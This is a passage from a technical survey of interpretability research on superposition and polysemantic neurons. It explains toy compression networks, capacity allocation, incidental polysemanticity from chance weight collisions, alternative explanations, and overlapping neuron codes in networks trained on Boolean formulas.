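The ReLU removes the two negative signals, but features 2 and 5 still appear to be present at 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove those signals too, but it would also lower the correct readout to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate for this. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the network reconstructs a single feature at strength 1 perfectly, but a feature at strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28. The bias suppresses false signals from absent features but distorts weak features that are present, and the trained networks learn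 a slight negative bias.

No bias can help when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. The layer then contains the same two numbers as if feature 2 alone were active at 0.62, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. This problem matters less when features are sparser. If each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide on 81 per cent of inputs. If each is present 10 per cent of the time (90 per cent sparsity), this falls to 8 per cent.

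The share of a dimension that each feature receives is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features together use its direction. For the pentagon, the share is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. Five features with 2/5 of a dimension each use up exactly two dimensions. As Shi and colleagues show, multiplying the numerator and denominator by ‖wᵢ‖² turns this formula into the feature capacity defined earlier, so the two papers from 2022 use the same measure under different names. They also give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of five unit directions in a plane, 7.5, which the regular pentagon attains.

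With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' shares of a dimension clustered at ¾, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅜. These correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms, which look like cubes with one face twisted. Opposite pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity.

Which features share a dimension also depends on how often they occur together. In the toy networks, features that always occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always appeared together. Features within a set barely overlapped, so nearly all the interference was between the sets. A similar effect could explain why a vision network uses the same neuron for cats and cars, which seldom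 appear in the same part of a photograph.

### Giving the hidden layer a ReLU

So far, nothing determines whether a feature of the pentagon sits in one neuron. The output of the network depends on W only through the product WᵀW. If we rotate all the directions by a rotation matrix O, the product becomes

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW,

so the rotated network gives the same output for every input. One rotation places feature 1 along an axis, where its participation ratio is 1, while another places it halfway between the axes, where the ratio is 2. Its share of a dimension is 2/5 in both cases. The loss doesn't favour either, because the hidden layer, like the residual stream of a language model, has no privileged basis.

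*Toy Models of Superposition* therefore repeats the experiment with a ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Rotation now makes a difference. A ReLU changes the point (1, −1) to (1, 0), but if we first rotate that point by 45° to (1.41, 0), the ReLU doesn't change it. The axes are now special, and we can read W directly as a table of features against neurons.

The researchers used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 25 per cent less important than the one before. For each network they show, they trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss, because training networks this small often produces a poor solution.

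| How often each feature is present | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| About 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons coexist over part of the range. In the second row, the three most important features have their own neurons, and the next three share the remaining two. The weights of these three, simplified to whole numbers, are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When one of them is active alone at strength 1, the two neurons output (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1), a binary code. The output layer can distinguish all three if the output for the first has a bias of −1.

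The definition of a polytopic feature is ambiguous for this code. All three features use both neurons equally if we judge by their weights, but only the first does if we judge by which neurons fire, because each of the others activates one neuron and inhibits the other. Those two would therefore count as single-neuron features in a study of active neurons alone, but as polytopic in a study of weights.

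In the sparsest networks, every feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own. Each neuron belongs to four pairs and therefore has four meanings, which satisfies the counting identity: 10 features × 2 places = 5 neurons × 4 meanings. Extreme sparsity thus makes every feature polytopic and every neuron polysemantic.

A weakness of this experiment is that the hidden ReLU only hinders the network, because copying the input to the output is a linear task. When the researchers gave the hidden neurons biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect. A task that needs the nonlinearity is better for studying individual neurons.

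### Computing absolute values

The study's next task is to output the absolute value of each feature. When a feature is present, it now takes a random value between −1 and 1, and the network has separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

ReLU neurons can compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training produces this solution. Each feature gets a pair of monosemantic neurons, like the pair described earlier for a signed quantity.

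A network with 100 features and 40 neurons can compute only 20 absolute values in this way. When each feature was present on at least 30 per cent of inputs, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 10 per cent, a few became slightly polysemantic. At 3 per cent, a small number of neurons represented many of the less important features, while neurons for the most important ones tended to remain monosemantic. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network was computing, at least approximately, with more features than its neurons could handle separately.

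Many neurons at intermediate sparsity had one large weight for a primary feature and smaller weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations have many causes. A method that uses only the inputs with the highest activations, as the Polysemanticity Index does with 50 image patches, could therefore misclassify it as monosemantic. The researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

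### The asymmetric superposition motif

To find out how a network computes with shared neurons, the researchers examined one small network weight by weight. Most of its neurons computed absolute values in the ordinary way. A few formed what the paper calls the asymmetric superposition motif, a recurring pattern of weights in which two features use the same neuron unequally. (A motif in this sense is a pattern of connections, not a neuron motif.)

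Suppose the two features, a and b, shared a neuron equally, for example with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1. The neuron would compute ReLU(a − b), which equals 1 when a = 1 and also when b = −1. In both cases it would add 1 to both outputs, so each feature would produce a false signal in the other's output as large as the true signal in its own.

In the asymmetric version, the input weights are 2 and −½, and the output weights are ½ and 2. The neuron computes

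s = ReLU(2a − b/2)

and adds s/2 to the output for a and 2s to the output for b. Both features still get the right value when they are active alone: a = 1 gives s = 2 and an output of 1 for a, while b = −1 gives s = ½ and an output of 1 for b. But the false signals are now very different. When b is active, it adds only ¼ to the output for a. When a is active, it adds 4 to the output for b.

Another neuron corrects the larger error by strongly inhibiting the output for b. For example, this neuron might compute ReLU(a) and have an output weight of −5 to b.

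| Input | Shared neuron | Output for a | Output for b without inhibition | Output for b with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, the sum for b is 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into zero. Inhibition works because the output can't fall below zero, so too much inhibition does no harm when b is absent. In the last row, both features are present, so both outputs should be 1. The output for a is only slightly too high, but the output for b is zero. Sacrificing b to preserve a makes sense if a matters more or if the two rarely occur together.

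The asymmetry would not help without the inhibition. If the input weights are c and −1/c and the output weights are 1/c and c, the two false signals are c² and 1/c². Their sum is lowest when c = 1, where the weights are equal in size. A larger c helps only because the second neuron can easily cancel the larger signal while the smaller one shrinks.

The inhibiting neuron also makes it harder to say where b is located. In the illustration, the neuron never responds to b, yet suppressing it would make b appear in the output at strength 4 whenever a = 1. Someone who ablated the neuron and looked only at b's output might wrongly conclude that it detects b. The evidence for the motif is limited to two instances in one network, and the researchers could not fully explain a few of that network's other weights. These instances show that a network can compute with shared neurons in this way, but not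 how common this is.

### Dividing up a limited capacity

In the experiments, important features consistently keep their own dimensions longest. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* explains this order as the best way to divide a limited budget of dimensions among features. At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce the loss, so a little more capacity must be equally useful to every feature that shares dimensions. A feature keeps a whole dimension if more capacity would be even more useful to it than to those features, and it gets none if even the first small amount would be less useful.

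To obtain exact results, the paper uses a network that squares the input to each neuron and adds up the squares, with the task of computing Σvᵢxᵢ². Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The best capacity for feature i is

Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2]/(κ − 3),

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. The constant λ makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The kurtosis κ is the average of xᵢ⁴, and it is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Sparse features therefore have high kurtosis. For a feature that is present with probability p and then takes a uniformly random positive or negative value, κ = 1.8/p.

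The formula applies when the kurtosis κ is above 3, the value for a bell curve. For example, a network might have three dimensions for five features with importances 3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and κ = 11, which corresponds to features present about 16 per cent of the time. Setting λ = 1 gives capacities of 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 3. The most important feature gets a whole dimension, the next three share the other two, and the network drops the last. In general, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least λ and none if it is at most 2λ/(κ − 1). Sparser features have higher kurtosis, so a wider range of importances, relative to λ, gets part of a dimension.

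At a kurtosis of 3 or less, sharing brings no advantage. Below 3, each increase in a feature's capacity helps more than the last, so the best allocation gives some features a whole dimension and the others nothing. In the example, the three most important features would each get a dimension. Experiments with ReLU and GeLU, a smoother variant, showed the same general pattern, with dense features switching abruptly from nothing to a whole dimension and sparse ones changing gradually.

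A feature with a capacity of 1 is guaranteed a dimension to itself, and the paper calls such a feature monosemantic. In the quadratic network, however, the feature has a neuron to itself only if W also has the right rotation. The sum of the squared neuron inputs is the squared length of Wx, which doesn't change under rotation, so this network has no privileged basis even though its hidden layer is nonlinear.

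The paper's geometric analysis shows that when a layer uses its full capacity, its features fall into blocks. Features in different blocks are at right angles, so interference occurs only within a block. Two features that point in opposite directions, for example, form a block with one dimension. If that dimension lies along a neuron's axis, the neuron is polysemantic, but each feature uses only that neuron. The compression network often forms small blocks like this, whereas the quadratic network puts all the features that share dimensions into one large block. No rotation can confine each feature in that large block to one neuron, so some features must be polytopic. Two networks with equally scarce dimensions can therefore differ in how far they spread their features over neurons.

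### Mathematical results from 2026

The 2022 experiments showed what training produced but did not prove how many active features such a layer can handle. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove this for the same formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They simplify the problem by making each feature either 0 or 1 and requiring the network to recover only which features are active.

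One of their cases has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with the directions spread so evenly that every pair has an overlap of exactly 1/7 or −1/7. If k features are active, the readout of an inactive feature is at most k/7, which occurs when all the false signals are positive. The readout of an active feature is at least 1 − (k − 1)/7, which occurs when they are all negative. A single threshold always separates active from inactive features if k/7 is less than 1 − (k − 1)/7, so k can be at most 3. The negative bias serves as the threshold.

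Such worst cases are rare. In one example with this layer, the network correctly recovers six active features. More generally, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a layer with m dimensions and evenly spread directions can handle every combination of up to about √m active features. If the features are active at random, it can handle nearly all combinations of up to roughly m/log n, where n is the number of features. Superposition can therefore work reliably when the number of active features stays within these limits. Every output needs nearly the same small negative bias, as in earlier experiments with trained networks.

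The proofs start from a suitable W, so they do not show that training would find one. The features do not vary in strength, and the hidden layer has no ReLU. The results therefore show how many features can share a layer, but not how many neurons each feature occupies.

Shi and colleagues add that a layer's capacity depends on how its features are read out. For one fixed linear readout to work for any k active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k². For an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activations, it need only grow in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors. A network's next layer can't run such a search, so the network may be unable to use a feature that an outside algorithm can recover. Computing new features with shared neurons has further limits.

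The survey also narrows some older claims. The kurtosis threshold of 3 applies only to the quadratic network and its loss, not to sparse features in general. The maps of when features share a dimension mostly show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best. When features are correlated, overlap between their directions can even help reconstruct them, and the directions may form clusters or cycles instead of regular shapes.

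### What carries over to trained networks

The basic results for toy networks are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of them independently, and their comments appear alongside the original paper. It is much less certain how far the results apply to other networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons will probably generalise, but that the geometric shapes, which it calls almost "too elegant to be true", may not.

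"Toy Models of Superposition" offers indirect evidence from larger networks. In InceptionV1, the proportion of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. Later layers detect rarer features, so this fits the prediction that rarer features share neurons more. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they represent rare features, such as "die" in German as opposed to English. However, the PRISM preprint found no consistent trend with depth across its four models. A stricter test would require measuring how often each feature of a real network occurs and how much it matters to the network's loss, which nobody can yet do for a complete set of features.

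Superposition may also be harder to avoid in language models than in toy networks. Penalizing the total activation of a toy network's hidden layer removes superposition but raises the loss. A language model represents many very rare features, such as facts about people who appear less than once in a million words. Without superposition, it might need far more neurons to perform equally well.

The most important limit of these experiments is that they show only one cause of polysemantic neurons. Features share neurons in them because there are fewer neurons than features, but random starting weights can also place several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them.

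## Neurons that become polysemantic without a shortage of neurons

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) calls sharing "incidental polysemanticity" when it begins by chance in the random starting weights and training then strengthens it. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary account of the same work, describes the network and its training in detail.

### A network with neurons to spare

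The network resembles the compression network of the previous section, except that it has at least as many hidden neurons as features (m ≥ n). It computes

x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx),

where row i of W, written Wᵢ, lists the weights of feature i on the m neurons. There are no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, so the hidden activations for feature i are simply Wᵢ. The starting weights are random and centred on zero, with a spread proportional to 1/√m.

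Training also penalises the sum of the absolute activations, multiplied by a small constant λ. Without this penalty, the hidden layer would have no privileged basis, as in the compression network. The penalty is smaller when a feature is concentrated on fewer neurons. A feature of length 1 spread evenly over four neurons has weights of ½, which add up to 2, while the same feature on one neuron has a single weight of 1.

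Lecomte et al. find that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. In this network, the noise would have to be distributed differently along the neurons' axes than along other directions, because independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation.

With the penalty, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁],

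where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The first term favours features of length 1, the second penalises interference, and the third is the penalty on activations. Giving each feature its own neuron makes the interference zero. So does placing two features on the same neuron with weights 1 and −1, like the opposite pairs in the previous section. The two arrangements have exactly the same loss, so nothing rewards the network for using an idle neuron.

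### How a feature settles in one neuron

As long as interference is negligible, the size of feature i's weight on neuron k changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ.

The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the second shrinks all of them at the same rate. A weight therefore grows only if it is above the threshold θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²). If λ = 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005.

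The threshold θ rises during training. The length of Wᵢ changes slowly compared with the individual weights, and setting its rate of change to zero gives θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖²/‖Wᵢ‖₁. This is an average of the feature's weights in which larger weights count for more. Weights below the average shrink to zero, which raises the average, so the next smallest weights start to shrink too. The process widens every gap between the weights and stops when only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

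Interference has little influence early on, because random lists of weights are nearly at right angles in a wide layer. It starts to matter when two features have few weights left and share a neuron. The outcome then depends on the signs of the two features' weights for that neuron.

Suppose two features share only one neuron, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The dot product of their weight vectors is 0.48, so each feature produces a false signal in the other's output. This interference pushes the larger weight toward zero with strength 0.48 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29 and the smaller with strength 0.48 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38. Usually the smaller weight drops to zero and its feature is represented by other neurons, although both weights can drop to zero. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a malign collision.

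If the weights are 0.8 and −0.6 instead, the dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it. In this benign collision neither feature affects the other, and the weights grow to about 1 and −1. By then both features have lost their weights on the idle neurons. Any tiny weight that reappeared there would be below the threshold and shrink again, so the two features stay on one neuron while other neurons represent no feature.

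### Counting the collisions

Each of the m neurons is equally likely to have a feature's largest starting weight. Whichever neuron that is for one feature, the probability that it is the same for another is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

The two weights have opposite signs in half of these pairs, which leaves about n(n − 1)/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

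With 64 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 × 63/512, or about 7.9, colliding pairs and about 3.9 polysemantic neurons. Even with four neurons per feature, the chance of no collision is only about 1 in 5,500. The same arithmetic explains why two people in a small group often share a birthday.

| Features | Neurons | Expected colliding pairs | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
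| 64 | 256 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 256 | 256 | 127.5 | 63.8 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 31.9 | 15.9 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted n²/m trend, and the constant of ¼ was fairly accurate. None of these networks had 64 features and 256 neurons, but the widest one has almost the same expected counts. The agreement is important because the theory assumes that the largest starting weight usually survives. A malign collision with a third feature could eliminate that weight first, and nobody has yet derived how often this happens.

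Adding neurons reduces collisions only slowly. A layer with n features can avoid superposition once it has n neurons, but it needs about n²/2 neurons before the expected number of colliding pairs falls to one. For 10,000 features, that is about 50 million neurons.

A similar threshold appears in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of sparse autoencoders. One of its proofs shows that with at least n² random neurons, each of n features has its own neuron that is strongly aligned with it from the start. Chance collisions could therefore also affect the autoencoders that researchers use to separate features.

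The least realistic part of the experiment is that no input contains two features. If both features of a benign pair were present, they would cancel out and the network would miss both. Unrelated features can occur together in natural data, though many pairs rarely do, and training would favor separating features that often occur together.

Even then, the penalty could keep two features on a neuron they already share. Giving one of them a small weight ε on an idle neuron reduces the squared error on joint inputs by about 2ε² but adds λε to the penalty, and the increase outweighs the reduction when ε is small enough. The preliminary experiments did not vary how often features coincide, so they do not show how quickly the number of shared neurons would fall.

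### Polysemantic neurons without polytopic features

In a typical outcome for 64 features and 256 neurons, about 4 neurons represent two features each, 56 represent one, and 196 represent none. Each feature is on a single neuron, so its participation ratio is 1. The counting identity holds because 64 features times 1 neuron per feature equals 256 neurons times an average of ¼ feature per neuron. So a polysemantic neuron is not evidence that any of its features is spread over other neurons.

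Taken alone, a benign pair can also look like superposition. It meets the formal definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, and each of its features has a capacity of only ½, as if the layer were crowded. We have to count features across the whole layer to see that it has only a quarter of a feature per dimension and plenty of unused space.

### Three alternatives to superposition

In *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan describes three other ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. He thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity we observe, and he does not demonstrate the alternatives in real models.

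The first is that features are at right angles but not aligned with neurons, as in the rotated example with two features. Since such features are surprising after a nonlinear function, Chan offers three explanations:

- Training may stop at a solution with low loss that isn't the best one. If features are sparse, they rarely interfere, so there is little pressure to tidy up the solution.
- A neuron may represent a weighted combination of features that are correlated in the data.
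- The computation may require the mixture. A network can multiply x and y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Neurons that help compute the first square respond when either x or y is large, although the problem has only two dimensions.

The explanation based on imperfect training has the best support. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made toy networks more monosemantic, without increasing the loss, by changing which local minimum training found, so at least some of the polysemanticity in those networks was unnecessary. Lecomte et al. show how such a solution can arise, but their pairs don't quite fit Chan's category, because the two features on a neuron point in opposite directions rather than at right angles. The neuron stores only the difference between their strengths, so rotating the layer can't separate them.

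Correlation is harder to assess because people may not notice it. For example, photographs can contain traces of the camera that took them. Retraining a network on data in which the two features vary independently would test this explanation, since the network should then be less likely to combine them. Chan doubts that correlation can explain the clearest cases in language models, where the features on a neuron seem completely unrelated. The multiplying neurons, like those in the rotated example, become monosemantic if we choose the sum and the difference as the features.

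Chan's second alternative is that the network represents features nonlinearly, so the meaning of an activation depends on its size. He cites the finding by Black and colleagues that scaling the activations of one InceptionV1 layer can change the network's classification from "cougar" to "fire screen". This shows that later layers respond differently to larger activations, but the scaled layer could still represent features linearly. For example, a later neuron that computes relu(h − 1) outputs 0 at h = 0.5 and 1 at h = 2, regardless of how h represents features.

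*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the size of a neuron's activation matters. For one neuron in a Llama model, technology news clustered around the middle of the activation range, while texts towards the top were a mix of technology and business. Suppressing activations only within a concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than suppressing the whole neuron.

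But this pattern doesn't require a nonlinear representation either. A neuron with a weight of 1 for business and ½ for technology would also have a different typical activation for each. Haider and colleagues also study entries of each layer's hidden state vector, where rotation alone could mix concepts. They leave the cause of the polysemanticity open.

The third alternative is a compact code that has no separate features in the usual sense. For example, one neuron could store three yes-or-no facts a, b and c as h = 4a + 2b + c, so that each combination gives a different whole number from 0 to 7. Later ReLUs could recover a as ReLU(h − 3) − ReLU(h − 4), subtract 4a from h, and then recover b in a similar way. The code works even when all three facts are true, so it doesn't depend on sparsity.

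But each additional fact requires twice the range or twice the precision, so the code quickly becomes impractical. Chan considers the known mathematical constructions too extreme for training to produce, though something similar might occur in networks that memorise a lot of random data. If the three facts count as features, the code is superposition rather than an alternative to it, because it puts three features in one dimension.

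A neuron may look polysemantic only because it detects a word with several meanings, such as "bank" in texts about rivers and money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a two-by-two design to separate the effect of a shared word from that of shared meaning in individual neurons. It makes sense to rule out simple word detection before looking for a cause in the network's capacity or training.

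### Telling chance from superposition

Chance collisions and superposition both predict fewer polysemantic neurons when a network is retrained with a wider layer, so the finding by Jermyn and colleagues that wider layers were more monosemantic doesn't decide between them. The two explanations differ in how the number of polysemantic neurons falls as the layer widens. If the cause is chance collisions, doubling the width halves the number, and some shared neurons remain even when neurons far outnumber features. Under superposition, the need to share disappears once every feature can have its own dimension. Applying this test to a language model would require a good estimate of its number of features, which nobody has.

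Retraining with new random weights tests whether the same features share a neuron again. In the network with 64 features and 256 neurons, a given pair of features has a 1 in 512 chance of sharing a neuron. With about four shared neurons per network, a pair would repeat by chance about once in roughly 130 retrainings. Frequent repetition would therefore rule out pure chance. Superposition would remain possible even if pairs didn't repeat often, because a crowded layer with interchangeable features could also pair them differently each time.

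Chance does not seem to fully explain polysemanticity in language models. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) looked for counterintuitive interference patterns that two small models shared. Interventions based on these patterns also had predictable effects on larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Purely random collisions would not transfer like this. But the method selects patterns that the small models share, so it doesn't measure how much polysemanticity is random. The transfer doesn't show that a shortage of dimensions caused the patterns either, because correlations in the training data could also make them recur.

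Changing the penalty can also help, because it has opposite effects in the two kinds of toy network. Penalising activations removed superposition in the experiments described earlier, but also raised the loss. In the network of Lecomte et al., the same kind of penalty leads to collisions. Removing it from that network would not produce monosemantic neurons, because the features would no longer line up with neurons at all, and nearly every neuron would have some weight for every feature. A researcher would need to check the angles between features as well as the number of meanings per neuron.

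*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests repairing a polysemantic neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training. Ideally, each copy would then take over one feature. This could also test whether the network needed to share the neuron. If the features separate and the loss stays the same, it didn't. If the loss falls clearly, the extra neuron was useful, as we would expect in a crowded layer. The paper gives no experimental results for this proposal.

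All these tests need a comparison with an untrained network. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that common quality scores for sparse autoencoders were broadly similar for trained and randomly initialized language models. A high score alone therefore can't show that training produced the features or explain why some of them share neurons.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from each cause. The final weights may not contain enough information to tell, in which case researchers would need a record of training. In a toy network with saved starting weights, researchers could test for chance directly by reversing the sign of one feature's largest starting weight on a shared neuron and training again. If chance caused the sharing, the collision should now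 be malign, and the two features should usually end up on different neurons.

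## Reading overlapping neuron groups from a network's weights

In the previous section's networks, a single neuron represented each feature, and chance determined which neurons represented two. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks for *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* that also had more neurons than they needed, but these networks spread each feature over a group of neurons, and the groups overlapped. The three researchers identified each group, which they call the feature's code, from the signs of the weights, without running the network on any input. A code is a neuron motif found in the weights, whereas Bleher finds groups by suppressing neurons.

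### Six neurons and three features

Suppose six neurons represent three features, with the codes A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5} and C = {1, 5, 6}. Neurons 1, 3 and 5 each belong to two codes, and the others each belong to one. An active feature adds 1 to every neuron in its code, and the readout for a feature is the average activation of its three neurons.

| Active features | Neurons 1 to 6 | Readout A | Readout B | Readout C |
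|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B and C | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

When only A is active, it activates every neuron in its own code and one neuron in each of the other two, so B and C each receive a false signal of 1/3. When A and B are both active, each activates a different one of C's neurons, and the false signal for C rises to 2/3. With a threshold of 1/2, C would be wrongly counted as present. Any threshold between 2/3 and 1 gives the right answer for every combination of the three features.

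In general, if each code has s neurons and any two codes share at most t, then k active features add a false signal of at most kt/s to the readout of an absent feature. A feature that is present reads at least 1. Present and absent features can therefore be told apart as long as kt is less than s, and larger codes help if the overlaps don't grow with them.

We can add a fourth code, D = {2, 4, 6}, which shares one neuron with each of the others. Every neuron is then polysemantic. If A, B and C are all active, D's readout is 1, exactly as if D were active alone. Nine neurons can hold 12 three-neuron codes, no two of which share more than one neuron. Each neuron then belongs to four codes (12 × 3 = 9 × 4). The layer represents more features than it has neurons, but the averages are only guaranteed to work for up to two active features.

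### Codes in a trained network

Adler and colleagues trained their networks to evaluate Boolean formulas, whose inputs are either true (1) or false (0). One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The formula sorted the inputs into eight pairs and was true if both members of at least one pair were true:

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₂ AND x₆) OR …

The features are the eight pairs. A single neuron can detect a pair by computing ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. The trained network performs roughly this calculation on several neurons at once.

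To find the codes, the researchers first select the neurons with a positive weight to the output, since these provide evidence that the formula is true. They then compare the weights from the two inputs of each pair, which are almost identical across the selected neurons. The code for a pair consists of the neurons to which both inputs have positive weights. These neurons also have a clearly negative bias, as an AND requires.

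The code for x₃ and x₁₁ is {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}. For x₉ and x₁₃ it is {0, 6, 8, 14}, and for x₅ and x₁₂ it is {6, 8, 9, 10, 15}. The first and third of these codes share neurons 6, 10 and 15, and neuron 4 belongs to four of the eight codes.

Inputs with two true values from different pairs are difficult for this network. If x₃ and x₄ are true, only neurons 0 and 4 receive positive weights from both, compared with six neurons for x₃ and x₁₁, which are a pair. Some false signal still reaches the output. Neuron 3 helps cancel it because it has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄ and a negative output weight, so it lowers the output when both are true. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so they largely cancel when that pair is true. Inhibition also removes a false signal in the asymmetric superposition motif.

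Weight sizes can also separate codes. In a network with two clauses (groups of inputs joined by AND), the codes were {1, 3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 3, 5}. The second clause had smaller weights to the shared neurons 1 and 3, so most of its signal came through neurons 2 and 5.

For formulas made of pairs, the researchers could recover the whole formula without knowing it in advance. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the one whose values correlated most strongly with its own. Absolute values are necessary because the weights of paired inputs have the same sign in some neurons and opposite signs in others. The method was almost always correct when the network had seen enough examples to learn the formula well.

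Eight neurons, one per pair, would have been enough for this task. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber the alternatives. With 16 neurons, there are about 519 million ways to give each of eight features its own neuron, but about 10²⁹ ways to give each feature a group of five. Most of those groupings may be useless, and the researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, this is another way for neurons to become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature, and it also makes the features polytopic.

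### Adding features until the codes run out

To measure how often codes appear, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 clauses. Each clause has four variables and counts as a feature. They used ten random formulas for each combination and 20,000 examples per formula. Half the examples made all four variables of some clause true, and the rest made only three of a clause's variables true.

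A neuron belongs to a clause's code if it has a positive output weight and positive weights from all four of the clause's variables. If the signs were random, the four variable weights would all be positive with probability 1/16. About half the neurons had positive output weights, so a clause in a network with 64 neurons would have about two coding neurons by chance. In trained networks with four clauses, a clause had 14 coding neurons.

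The codes got smaller as the researchers added clauses. About half the weights to each neuron were negative, which helps the network distinguish four variables in the same clause from four in different clauses. A neuron with 16 positive weights has room for four clauses that don't overlap. If half of N neurons can hold codes, they have room for 2N coding positions, or 2N/F for each of F clauses. With 32 neurons, this predicts two coding neurons per clause at 32 clauses and one at 64. The trained networks had almost exactly two at 32 clauses and slightly more than one at 64.

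In all three sizes of network, errors began when the average fell to between 1.5 and 2 coding neurons per clause, at about the point where there were as many clauses as neurons. The number of clauses with no code rose along with the errors. From about 15 to 20 clauses onward, in networks of every size, patterns with three positive weights and one negative were slightly more common than chance, but they did not prevent these errors. Adler and colleagues conclude that the network has no "Plan B". They also acknowledge that these networks do not really achieve superposition, because they start to fail as soon as features outnumber neurons.

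The formula 2N/F is a rough estimate, not a strict limit, because it doesn't account for overlap between clauses. Random signs give N/32 coding neurons per clause regardless of the number of clauses. This equals 2N/F at 64 clauses and exceeds it when there are more. The point of failure also depends on the task. With 64 inputs instead of 32, the same calculation would allow twice as many clauses for the same number of neurons, and the researchers report that networks trained on two-variable clauses could handle many more clauses.

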